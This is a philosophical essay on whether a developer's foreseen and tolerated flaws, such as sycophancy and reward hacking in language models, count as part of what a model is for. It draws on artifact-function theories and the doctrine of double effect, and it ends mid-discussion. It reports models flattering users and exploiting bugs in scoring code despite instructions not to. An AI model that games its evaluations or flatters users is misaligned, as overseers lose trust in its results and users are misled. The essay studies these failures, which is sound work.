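# Foreseen side effects and artifact function: does a designer's tolerance make a flaw part of what a system is for?

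## Why a knowingly shipped flaw raises a question about function

An artifact's function is what it is for, as opposed to the other things it does. A laptop fan's function is to cool the processor, but it also hums. A painkiller's function is to relieve pain, but it may also make the patient drowsy. The hum and the drowsiness are side effects because the makers neither aimed at them nor needed them as a means to anything else. Both makers know about these effects, and the drug company prints a warning on the packet. If a maker knows about an effect and sells the product anyway, can that make the effect part of what the product is for? The question matters for AI because developers sometimes release language models (programs that learn from examples to produce text) knowing that the models flatter users or cheat on tasks.

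Philosophers use "artifact" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of artifacts as objects that people make intentionally to accomplish some purpose. Wood shavings do not qualify, because the carver does not set out to make them. Software may qualify, and a language model fits the definition well.

The physical facts about an artifact do not always determine which of its effects is its function. Manufacturers sell diphenhydramine both as an allergy remedy, where drowsiness is a side effect, and as a sleeping aid, where drowsiness is the intended effect. The drug is chemically the same in both products, so it is natural to look to people's purposes, as intentionalist theories do. These theories hold that the intentions of those who design, make or use an artifact fix its function.

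A function also sets a standard. Artiga points out in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that computer fans are supposed to cool computers and malfunction if they don't. Philosophers call a function that sets such a standard a proper function. A rough check for one is whether an item that lacked the effect would be defective. A silent fan would not be defective, so by this check making noise is not a proper function of fans.

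An artifact can do its job and still be faulty. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) distinguish dysfunction, where an artifact does its job less well than one can justifiably expect, from misfunction, where it does its job but also produces an unwanted side effect. Their example of misfunction is a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn its user. Not every unwanted side effect counts as misfunction. Few people, for example, would call a car faulty because it produces exhaust fumes. Floridi and colleagues explain the difference by whether the side effect is avoidable. Other cameras take pictures without overheating, but in 2015 most drivers had no clean car of comparable cost and convenience available to them. They allowed that exhaust might come to count as misfunction as such cars became more common.

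### How training produces flaws that nobody asked for

A language model gets most of its behaviour from training, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers take a model that has learned from a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the model is updated to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

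These signals stand in for what the developer wants. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) explains that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automatic tests for working code. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call T − P the proxy gap, where T is the true worth of a response and P is the proxy reward that training uses. Because training pushes P up, it tends to make responses that score well on P but poorly on T more common, whether or not anyone had them in mind.

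ChatGPT developed a harmless flaw after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, when its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI had "unknowingly" rewarded creature metaphors. The reward meant to encourage a playful style scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above otherwise comparable answers in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality, partly because engineers reused model-written text as training material.

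Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests, can arise in much the same way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only cases in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

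Part of the explanation lies in training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more agreeable. The direction of change depends on the covariance, across the answers the model gives before this training, between endorsing the user's belief and earning a high learned reward. For a yes-or-no property such as endorsement, the covariance is

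p(1 − p) × (average reward of endorsing answers − average reward of the rest),

where p is the share of answers that endorse the belief. The first factor is positive unless the model always endorses or never does, so the sign depends on the gap in average reward. Suppose a model endorses a mistaken belief in 40% of its answers, and the reward model gives those answers 0.6 on average and the others 0.5. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024. It is positive, so a little training makes endorsement more frequent. Nobody has to want this, and a slight tilt in the raters' preferences can be enough to set the direction.

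Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, but the strength of that preference varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In each of the three collections of human preferences it examines, raters more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this preference came from cases where agreeing was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in one collection favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Whether human feedback teaches flattery therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge, and the developer could change both.

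The other flaw is reward hacking, which Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. The evaluation organisation METR described clear cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), where models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked, the models could say that users would not want this, but telling them to stop had little effect. In METR results that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts under the original prompt, in 80% when the prompt also asked it not to cheat, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use methods the task's designer likely intended. Because a successful hack raises the score, a hack that goes unnoticed during training makes further hacks more likely.

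Wang and colleagues class sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking because flattery also exploits the proxy gap. This classification has some merit, but it is useful to distinguish the two terms, because flattery gives many users something they like, at least in the moment, while a coding model that rigs its own tests gives the user a program that may not work.

Training also complicates an older dispute about whether software can malfunction. Floridi and colleagues argue that apparent software malfunctions are usually design errors, and that a type of program can misfunction only in a limited sense. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object to the claim that every software failure without a hardware cause is a design error. They trace that claim to two presuppositions about software and its makers, one of which they call "complete control". That presupposition fits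 a trained model badly, whatever its merits for hand-written code, since developers may not know why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI, for example, took months to find out why its models were talking about goblins.

### The argument from acceptance

If sycophancy and reward hacking were always surprises, they would be unintended on anyone's account. But developers test their models before release, and they learn about many of the flaws in time to do something about them. One argument holds that this knowledge changes the status of the flaw:

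1. If a designer intends an artifact to have an effect, then producing that effect is one of the artifact's functions.
2. A designer who knowingly accepts an effect intends it.
3. Developers have released models knowing and accepting that the models flatter users or reward hack.

Therefore, flattering users or reward hacking is a function of those models.

The argument is valid. Premises 2 and 3 imply that the developers intended the flaw, and premise 1 then implies that the flaw is part of the system's function. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word such as "accept" or "intend" changes its meaning between steps of the argument.

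Premise 1 follows from the simplest intentionalist theories. Premise 3 is a claim about what particular companies knew and did. Developers do measure these flaws. Anthropic, for instance, reported in its June 2026 safety documentation that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But measuring a flaw doesn't mean accepting it, and a company may release a flattering model without having recognised the flattery. OpenAI says it did not catch the problem before it released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

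The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which applies well beyond AI. The designer of the laptop fan knows that it will hum and approves the design. Premise 2 implies that the designer intends the hum, and premise 1 then makes humming one of the things the fan is for. The same steps make drowsiness a function of the painkiller and pollution a function of the car. Floridi and colleagues, however, write that the car's designers did not intend the pollutants, although modern engineers know that cars pollute and "choose to manufacture them nevertheless". This directly contradicts premise 2, but they present it as an observation about an ordinary case and do not argue for it.

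A defender of the argument from acceptance could answer that fans and cars are poor comparisons for flattery. A designer who wants a fan has to accept some noise. Flattery seems more optional, since a developer could reweight the rewards, change the instructions to raters or delay the release. If so, flattery is a tolerated effect, meaning one that the maker foresees, does not want, could avoid or reduce by giving something up, and leaves in place. Leaving it in place looks more like a decision than accepting unavoidable noise does, and the argument is most plausible for tolerated effects.

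This reply is awkward because Floridi and colleagues also use avoidability to distinguish misfunction from ordinary side effects. If comparable models can do the same work with less flattery, then the flattering model is faulty by their test. The same fact therefore makes the developer's acceptance look most like an intention and the flattery look most like a malfunction. These verdicts conflict, because an effect that is part of an artifact's function is hardly a fault in it.

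GPT-5.5's habit of talking about goblins also counts somewhat against the argument. The model began training before OpenAI had found the cause of the habit. Employees noticed it as soon as they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and they added a written instruction to curb it. OpenAI released the model with the habit still present, but it would be strange to conclude that talking about goblins is one of the things GPT-5.5 is for. A defender might say that the added instruction shows OpenAI did not really accept the habit. That may be right, but developers also take partial measures against flattery and reward hacking. If a partial remedy is enough to show that a developer has not accepted a flaw, premise 3 will be true of fewer releases than it first appears.

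### What turns on the answer

If the argument's conclusion is true, a flattering model is working as made. Its flattery may be regrettable, but a user who called it a fault would be mistaken about what the product is. If flattery were a proper function, a model that stopped flattering people would even be failing at part of its job, as a fan fails when it stops cooling. Developers do not talk this way. Anthropic, for example, listed the fall in sycophancy among Sonnet 5's improvements. A defender of the argument could use a weaker sense of "function" that sets no standard, but we could then infer much less from the conclusion about whether the model is working properly.

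If the conclusion fails, flattery might still be a defect, like the camera's overheating, or a by-product of a model that works properly, like a car's exhaust. Which it is depends on what comparable models can do, and the answer may change as training methods improve. The remedy also differs. Repairing one camera is no use when every camera of that design overheats, and Floridi and colleagues observe that such a fault calls for a recall. A tendency that training has built into a model is likewise present in every copy.

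Whether a flaw is a function also affects how we explain it. Artiga notes that an artifact's function helps to explain why the artifact exists and has its structure. A laptop has a fan, for example, because the fan cools it. If flattery is a function of a model, its purpose should help explain something about the model. If it is a by-product, we explain it by the raters and the reward signals, and that explanation may be complete.

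Deciding whether a flaw is part of a product's function doesn't settle whether the developer is to blame, because people are also responsible for side effects. A drug company that left drowsiness off the packet could not defend itself to a driver who dozed off at the wheel by saying that the drug is for pain. OpenAI kept the two questions separate in its statements about the GPT-4o update. It wrote that the model had validated doubts and fuelled anger in ways that "were not intended", and that its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. It also called the launch "the wrong call" and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

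Responsibility can increase even without intention. De Haas and Houkes observe that if every software failure were a design error, software engineers would have more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artifacts, and design errors are by definition unintended. An effect can also be a function without anyone being at fault, as pain relief is. A critic who thinks a company wronged its users by shipping a flattering model therefore does not need the argument from acceptance, and the company would not answer the critic by refuting that argument.

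## How a maker's intention gives an artifact its function

Under premise 1 of the argument from acceptance, every effect that a designer intends is one of the artifact's functions. Most intentionalist theories include a similar claim, but they require different states of mind. Some require a purpose, and others require a plan that users can follow or a belief about what the artifact can do. If any of them required only that the designer know about an effect and put up with it, premise 2 would be unnecessary, because acceptance would confer function without having to count as intention.

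In a filament light bulb, electric current heats the filament until it glows, so the bulb lights the room and also warms it. The maker needs the filament to be hot because that is how the bulb gives light. The warmth that escapes into the room adds nothing to the lighting, but the maker knows about it and sells the bulb anyway. Artiga counts the heat that bulbs give off among the effects that nobody intends, and few people would say that an ordinary bulb is for heating a room.

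### Purposes and assigned functions

Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, quotes the philosopher Karen Neander's 1991 definition of an artifact's function as "the purpose or end for which" an agent designed or made it or, at a minimum, put it in place or retained it. Retaining a thing may take no more than leaving it where it is, but even then the agent must do so for a purpose. A manufacturer who makes a light bulb for its light may know that it will also give off warmth, but under this definition only the purpose counts.

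Neander is more lenient about belief. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she requires only that a designer "believes or hopes" the device will work as wanted and chooses it for that reason. A designer can therefore give a device a function without being sure it will work. The bulb's maker is certain about the warmth but only tolerates it. However certain the maker is, the warmth is not a function of the bulb, because the maker neither wants it nor chooses the design for it.

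People can also give an object a function by using it. Suppose a farmer hangs the same bulb over a box of chicks to keep them warm. On Neander's view, warming the chicks becomes a function of that bulb at once, just as driving a nail becomes a function of a shoe's heel when someone uses it as a hammer. The farmer and the manufacturer both know that the bulb gives off heat, but only the farmer wants the heat for something.

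In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle treats functions as something that people assign to objects. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, identifies two conditions that the book sets for this. The object and the effect must belong to a larger system partly defined by values, purposes or goals. The object must also be supposed to produce the effect, so it can have the function even if it never does. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, says more briefly that "functions are causes that serve a purpose". He argues that we say the heart's function is to pump blood because we value survival. If the most important thing in the universe were to glorify God with a thumping noise, the heart's function would be to thump. A bulb causes both light and warmth, so on this account it takes someone's purposes to make one of them a function and the other a side effect. Knowing that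 the bulb causes warmth is not enough to make warmth one of its functions.

Searle holds that some functions depend on acceptance. A banknote works as money only because people collectively accept it as money, and he calls this a status function. People who accept a banknote agree that a piece of paper counts as money, even if they dislike the currency. A developer who reluctantly accepts flattery makes no such agreement about the model, so a defender of the argument cannot treat that acceptance as the kind that creates a status function. Kroes also notes that an object cannot perform a status function through its physical features alone. A model flatters because of its training, and it would go on flattering whatever anyone agreed.

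Kroes uses a coin to illustrate a gap in Searle's theory. Someone may assign a coin the job of turning a screw, but that does not make it a screwdriver, and Searle offers no way to separate this accidental function from a proper one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for intentionalist theories generally. If intentions are the only source of functions, the difference between accidental and proper functions has to lie in the intentions themselves. This matters for premise 1 because an accidental function sets no standard for the object, so a coin that slips out of the screw is not a faulty coin. Intention might make flattery a function only in this weaker sense.

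Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, argues that the standards for artifacts are part of reality, not only of our concepts. Her account of making an artifact is also more demanding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stop sign exists only if its maker understands what stop signs are for, knows how to build one, intends to build one that will fulfil that function, and is reasonably successful. A cosmic ray that happened to turn a sheet of scrap metal red with white lettering would not have made a stop sign. The bulb's manufacturer understands what heaters are for and knows how to make something that gives off heat, but it does not intend to build a heater. Koslicki, in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a family of accounts, including Baker's, on which an artifact is what its author intended it to be. On these accounts, the content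 of the intentions guiding the author's work is what counts, and a maker can know a great deal about an effect without having any such intention about it.

### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what people do with artifacts. A use plan is a series of considered actions in which someone handles objects to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, a person puts water in the pot and ground coffee in the filter. On this view, designers mainly construct such plans and communicate them to users, and an artifact's functions are the capacities that matter to a plan.

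Their ICE theory (for intention, causal role and evolution) states when an agent is justified in ascribing a capacity to an artifact as a function, relative to a use plan. It has three conditions:

- **I:** The agent believes that the artifact has the capacity, and that the plan leads to its goals partly because of that capacity.
- **C:** The agent can justify these beliefs.
- **E:** The agent has communicated the plan to others and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that the designer holds them.

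The bulb's manufacturer meets many of these conditions for warmth. It believes on good evidence that the bulb can warm a room, and it may tell users so by printing a warning on the box. But the plan is to fit the bulb, switch it on and see by its light, and the manufacturer does not believe that warming the room is what makes this plan work. The warning is meant to keep users' fingers away from the heat, not to get users to rely on it. Houkes and Vermaas place a car's noise and pollution among the "other things that the artefact can do". Under a different plan, the same capacity can be a function. They note that an aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose and a blood thinner for someone who takes a lower dose every day. Similarly, warming can be a function of the bulb under the farmer's plan, which relies on its heat.

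None of these conditions requires anyone to want the effect. A designer could regret a capacity and still believe that the plan depends on it. Suppose a developer offers a chatbot for cheering people up and concludes, with some embarrassment, that it works partly because it flatters them. If the developer could justify this belief and passed it on with the plan, the ICE theory would allow flattery as a function. The flattery would qualify because it contributes to the plan. Accepting an effect that contributes nothing to the plan would not make that effect a function.

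De Ridder (2006) quotes an earlier, stricter version of the theory in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*. That version required that the people who developed the plan had "intentionally selected" the artifact for the capacity. By that wording, someone would have to choose the cheering chatbot for its flattery. As Artiga points out, both versions are mainly about when people are justified in ascribing a function to an artifact, not what it is for an artifact to have one.

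### Intention combined with a history of copying

Artiga's own proposal, the Dual-Aspect Theory, is about having a function. It says that an effect F of an object x is a paradigm case of artifact function if and only if:

1. x belongs to a type whose members people have reproduced at least partly because they performed F, and
2. some agent with control designs x, produces it or intends to use it for F-ing.

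An effect that meets only one of the two conditions, intention and success, is a marginal case of function, and an effect that meets neither is not a function. Driving nails meets both, since people intend hammers to do it and hammers succeed. An amulet against the evil eye meets only the intention condition, since no amulet has ever protected anyone from it. The intention need not be the designer's. Spencer Silver, who invented the adhesive behind Post-it notes, was trying to make a super-strong glue. The notes' present function comes from the intentions of the people who use them and from the success that keeps the notes in production.

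Manufacturers design bulbs to give light and keep making them because they do. Bulbs also warm the room, but manufacturers neither design them nor keep making them for that, so warming the room is not even a marginal function of an ordinary bulb. If a farmer used a bulb to keep chicks warm, the farmer's intention would make warming chicks a marginal function of that bulb. If a company designed heat lamps for chicks and kept making them because they worked, warming chicks would be a paradigm function of those lamps.

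The words "with control" mean that people cannot confer functions just by thinking. Someone may decide that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest, but it does not acquire that function, because the person has no power to intervene on it. Artiga understands control broadly, to include making an object, changing it, moving it and even deliberately leaving it alone, as when a gardener leaves plants uncut to annoy an allergic neighbour. Developers have this kind of control over their models, and a maker who tolerates an effect they could reduce will normally meet the requirement. But control is not enough to confer a function. The agent must also design, make or use the object for the effect, as the gardener uses the plants to annoy the neighbour.

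### Prototypes, amulets and accidents

Under these theories, acceptance alone does not confer function, so the argument needs premise 2 to turn acceptance into intention. Premise 1 has better support, and much of it comes from objects with no record of success. Artiga argues that Edison's first light bulb already had the function of producing light, and that Otto Gideon Sundback's first zip already had the function of joining two pieces of clothing. Theories that derive function from a history of copying, as Ruth Millikan's partly does, need some addition to explain this, because the first object of its kind was not copied from an earlier one. An intentionalist can explain it by the inventor's purpose alone. Even a prototype zip that jammed would have been for joining edges, which is why we would call it a failure.

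Some artifacts have functions they can never perform, which philosophers call phantom functions. Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy, amounts to one part of duck liver and heart in 10⁴⁰⁰ parts of water. Artiga observes that when scientists object that it cannot cure anything, they are assuming that curing illness is its function. Bamford makes a related point about the lotions that men once rubbed on their heads to cure baldness. The lotions made men neither grow hair nor grow taller, so their actual effects cannot explain why only hair growth was their function. It was their function because people made, advertised and used the lotions to grow hair.

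Bamford's main example is the fire escape. In 1860 New York City began to require fireproof balconies and stairs on the outside of large tenements that had no fireproof staircase inside. Many of these structures were so badly built or obstructed that they were little use in a fire. Tenants dried washing, stored household goods and slept on them. Bamford argues that escape was still their function because the city required them for escape and misusing them was an offence. Magistrates were reluctant to fine or imprison tenants for misuse, but their leniency did not make storage part of what a fire escape is for. The magistrates had not designed the fire escapes, so this was not a maker's tolerance, but they knew about the misuse and had the power to punish it.

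De Ridder objects that a designer's intention cannot confer just any function, since a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks does not thereby produce one. The ICE theory rules out such cases by requiring justified beliefs about what the object can do. Artiga resists making this justification a general requirement, partly because homeopathic remedies seem to have functions without it. The dispute matters little to the argument from acceptance, since language models clearly can flatter.

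Another objection is that artifacts often have functions nobody planned. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, points out that Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria treatment. Popsicles began when Frank Epperson left a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. Eaton also thinks it would take something like magic for a maker's goals to pass into an inanimate object.

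An intentionalist can answer much of this. In Eaton's account, someone noticed that the accidental product was useful and selected it for reproduction, and Neander's definition allows that person's purpose to supply the function. The charge of magic has less force against a theory like Searle's, on which a function depends on people's attitudes to the object and nothing has to pass into it. Latent functions are harder to accommodate. For example, a totem pole may strengthen a group's identity without anyone intending it to. But even a decisive example of an unintended function would not refute premise 1, which says only that intending an effect is enough to make it a function.

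### Intended effects that are not functions

The prototypes and amulets do not show that intention is always enough. In those cases the maker intends the object to be used for the effect, but makers intend many other things as well. Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, gives several examples. In 1983 W&T Avery introduced a shop scale, the Avery 1770, and immediately began redesigning it to be easier to manufacture. The new model, which appeared in 1986, had four main components instead of eight, and workers or machines could add each of them to the base from above. Avery's intention to make the scale easier to manufacture shaped its design, but the old and new models had the same function. BMW similarly changed its design requirements to make old cars easier to take apart, so that it could recover the parts and materials, but being dismantled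 is not a function of a BMW.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that being easy to assemble is a property of the scale, not an effect it produces. That reply may work for the Avery redesign, but not for revenue. Vaesen suggests that a typical engineer is mainly interested in generating revenue or meeting the goals of a business model. If Avery intended its new scale to make money, then making money was an intended effect, and premise 1 makes it one of the scale's functions. But poor sales would not make an accurate scale defective as a scale.

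De Ridder mentions in a footnote that manufacturers apparently design light bulbs to stop working after a certain number of hours, and that one might take this as evidence that wearing out is part of a bulb's proper function. He sets the question aside as a quibble over terms, but it matters for premise 1, which implies that if the makers intend bulbs to burn out, then burning out is part of what bulbs are for. A bulb that shone for years beyond its planned life would then, surprisingly, be failing at part of its function.

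Vaesen argues that the word "function" should not be stretched to cover everything the maker or user wants. The example is the Tricho System, a machine from the 1920s that removed unwanted hair with X-rays. It worked, but it also caused skin damage and cancer, and the US Food and Drug Administration banned it in the 1940s. If a modern razor's function were safe hair removal and the Tricho System's were simply hair removal, each would be good at its own job, and it would be hard to say why the razor is better. It is simpler to say that they share a function and that we also expect artifacts not to injure us.

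Vaesen's closest parallel to a flawed AI model is Windows 95. He cites an estimate that the original release contained more than 13,000 defects that Microsoft had decided to fix later because it valued reaching the market early more. He treats the bugs as a sign of Microsoft's commercial ambition but says they had nothing to do with its intention to make something that would operate a PC. He does not ask whether Microsoft intended the bugs themselves or only the early release. Either way, on his view, the bugs could reflect the company's purposes without being what Windows was for.

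These cases call for a narrower premise 1: if a designer intends an artifact to be used for an effect, then producing that effect is one of its functions. On this version, giving light is still a function of the bulb and protection is still a function of the amulet, but earning revenue and burning out no longer count as functions. The restriction is principled because the ICE theory already ties functions to use plans, and the Dual-Aspect Theory requires that someone design, produce or use the object for the effect.

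Bamford would widen the restriction slightly, because a designer may intend an artifact to affect people who do not operate it. A theatre audience does not work the lights, and a government may want a prison to look forbidding to people who will never enter it. He looks instead to the design brief, which is the set of requirements an artifact must satisfy in the conditions where people will use it. A brief may be vague or merely implied. The requirements about what the artifact is supposed to do give it its function. The designer must also eliminate or control expected effects that nobody wants. Someone designing train seats may expect passengers to put their feet on them and choose a harder-wearing seat, but this does not make the seats footrests. Flattery would likewise enter a developer's brief as something to control, unless the developer actually works to different requirements from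 the ones it publishes.

Narrowing premise 1 breaks the argument from acceptance unless premise 2 also changes. Under premise 2, a designer who knowingly accepts an effect intends it. For the argument to work with the narrower premise 1, knowingly accepting an effect would have to mean intending it as something the artifact is there to provide. This much stronger claim about acceptance implies that a manufacturer who accepts that its bulbs warm the room means them to serve as heaters. A defender can avoid this claim by keeping the broad version of premise 1, but must then say that earning money is a function of every product a company designs to make a profit.

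## Whether foreseeing an effect amounts to intending it

Premise 2 of the argument from acceptance is that a designer who knowingly accepts an effect intends it. Nothing in this premise is specific to designers, so if it is true of a company that ships a flattering model, it should also be true of a doctor who prescribes a drug with side effects, or a pilot who expects his bombs to kill bystanders. Philosophers and theologians have argued about such cases for centuries, mostly to determine when a person may cause a death. That is a different question from what an artifact is for, but many of their answers rely on a distinction between what a person intends and what a person only foresees. Premise 2 eliminates that distinction for any effect the person knowingly accepts.

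### Double effect

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas held that a private person may defend himself even if doing so kills the attacker. Augustine had rejected this because he believed that such defense always involves some excessive self-love. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. The defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". Aquinas also thought that using more force than necessary is unlawful, and that only someone with public authority, such as a soldier, may intend to kill.

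Scholars disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If the word covered only a person's ultimate end, a person defending himself could choose his attacker's death as a means of staying alive and still not intend it. Mangan (1949) argues in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* that the word also covers means. He points out that Aquinas describes public officials as intending to kill for the sake of the common good, which makes the killing a means. Mangan's reading also suits artifacts better, since the maker of a light bulb surely intends the filament to be hot, though only as a means to light.

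Later theologians developed these ideas into the doctrine of double effect. In Mangan's formulation, a person may perform an act that will have both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The person has a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

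Mangan illustrates the doctrine with a story from the First Book of Maccabees. In a battle against a hostile king, a soldier called Eleazar saw an elephant in royal harness and thought the king was riding it. He fought his way to the animal, went underneath and stabbed it, foreseeing that it would crush him when it fell. Eleazar knowingly accepted his death, but being crushed did nothing to bring the elephant down, and it would be odd to say that he intended to be crushed.

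The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the standard modern example, a pair of bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will also kill civilians. We can suppose that both are equally certain of the deaths and kill the same number of civilians. Defenders of the doctrine say that only the terror bomber intends the deaths, and that this can make terror bombing wrong where tactical bombing is permissible. If they are right about the intentions, premise 2 is false, because the tactical bomber knowingly accepts the deaths without intending them.

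Someone could accept what defenders of the doctrine of double effect say about the pilots' intentions and reject what they say about morality. Many people think that tactical bombing is just as bad as terror bombing when it kills as many civilians. This is an objection to the doctrine, but it doesn't show that the two pilots have the same aim. Only the distinction between intended and foreseen effects matters for artifact function, and one can accept it without accepting the rest of the doctrine.

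The fourth condition, about proportionate reasons, is easy to mistake for a test of intention. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine would act indefensibly, even if the doctor wanted only to stop the pain. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life has an excellent reason and may regret the loss, but still intends to remove the leg. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against this sort of confusion. A person can regret a harm, keep it as small as possible and cause it for a good end, and still intend it as a means.

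The same goes for a developer's reasons for releasing a model. Suppose a model flatters its users, but the company releases it because it is much better than its predecessor at spotting dangerous prescriptions. That might be a proportionate reason, but it would not show that the company didn't intend the flattery, since the company might also be relying on flattery to attract customers. Another company might release a flattering model just to beat a rival by a week. Its reason would be a poor one, but it need not have intended the flattery.

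Michael Walzer, whose work on war the encyclopedia discusses, argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take on extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. A developer that refused an easy remedy for flattery would fail this requirement. We might also suspect that it wanted the flattery, since people don't usually put up with something unwanted that they could easily get rid of. But the refusal would only be evidence of that intention, and it could have other explanations, such as carelessness.

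### The case for counting foreseen effects as intended

Aquinas's remarks on killing by chance, in the next article of the *Summa*, seem to support premise 2, but they do not show that knowing about an effect means intending it. He says that a person who ought to remove a cause of death and does not is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". A developer who leaves a known flaw in place looks rather like this person. But the guilt Aquinas describes comes from neglecting a duty. He applies the remark to people who fail to take enough care, and some of them will have foreseen nothing.

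Jeremy Bentham offered more direct support in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which divides intentional consequences into two kinds. A consequence is directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of it did not lead them to act. Criminal lawyers still use the term "oblique intention".

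Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. He imagines several versions of the event:

- Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, or thought there was no danger of it. The killing was unintentional.
- Tyrrel aimed at a stag and did not wish to kill the king, but saw that he was as likely to hit one as the other, and shot anyway. The killing was obliquely intentional.
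- Tyrrel killed the king in order to rob him. The killing was directly intentional, as a means.
- Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred, purely for the pleasure of destroying him. The killing was directly intentional, as an end.

A developer who wants only a useful assistant, but releases a model knowing that it flatters people, is like the Tyrrel who aimed at the stag. Bentham would say that this developer obliquely intends the flattery, so Premise 2 is true if "intends" includes oblique intention.

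Premise 1 is plausible for direct intention but not for oblique intention. The maker of a light bulb directly intends the light and obliquely intends the warmth, but the bulb is only for the light. In Bentham's terms, both effects are intentional, but we still need to distinguish direct from oblique intention to say which one is a function.

Nearly a century later, Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), proposed dropping the distinction from the definition of intention. He thought it best, "for purposes of exact moral or jural discussion", to count as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He reasoned that we can't escape responsibility for a bad consequence we foresaw by pleading that we didn't desire it. He also said that such consequences are "clearly chosen or willed by us".

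Sidgwick conceded that when people speak of the intention of an act, they usually mean the consequences that the person desired. He recommended widening "intention" to cover everything we are responsible for foreseeing, and he used "motive" for the consequences that a person desires. His reason concerns responsibility, but someone who accepts it could instead conclude that we are responsible for more than we intend. An intentionalist who adopted Sidgwick's terms would have to rewrite premise 1, because a designer's motives would then be a much better guide to an artifact's function than the designer's intentions.

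His own illustration is a man who commits perjury to save the life of a parent or benefactor. He says that the man's intention may be wrong although his motive is good. That seems right, but it doesn't require the wide definition. Lying is the man's means of saving the life, so he intends it on a narrow definition too.

Including effects that are merely probable causes further problems. A surgeon may attempt an operation that will probably kill the patient, because the patient will certainly die without it. On Sidgwick's definition, the surgeon intends the patient's death, even while doing everything possible to prevent it. The definition also implies that a laptop's makers intend it to wear out, gather dust and eventually become electronic waste. Under the broad version of premise 1, these would all be functions of the laptop.

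Roderick Chisholm defended a more cautious principle in his 1970 paper *The Structure of Intention*. It is called the diffusiveness principle because it spreads intention from what a person aims at to what the person knows will follow. Boyle and Sullivan (1977) explain how it differs from Sidgwick's view in *The diffusiveness of intention principle*. Suppose a person intends P and foresees that bringing about P will bring about Q.

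- **Sidgwick:** the person intends Q.
- **Chisholm:** the person intends P and Q together, but does not thereby intend Q by itself.

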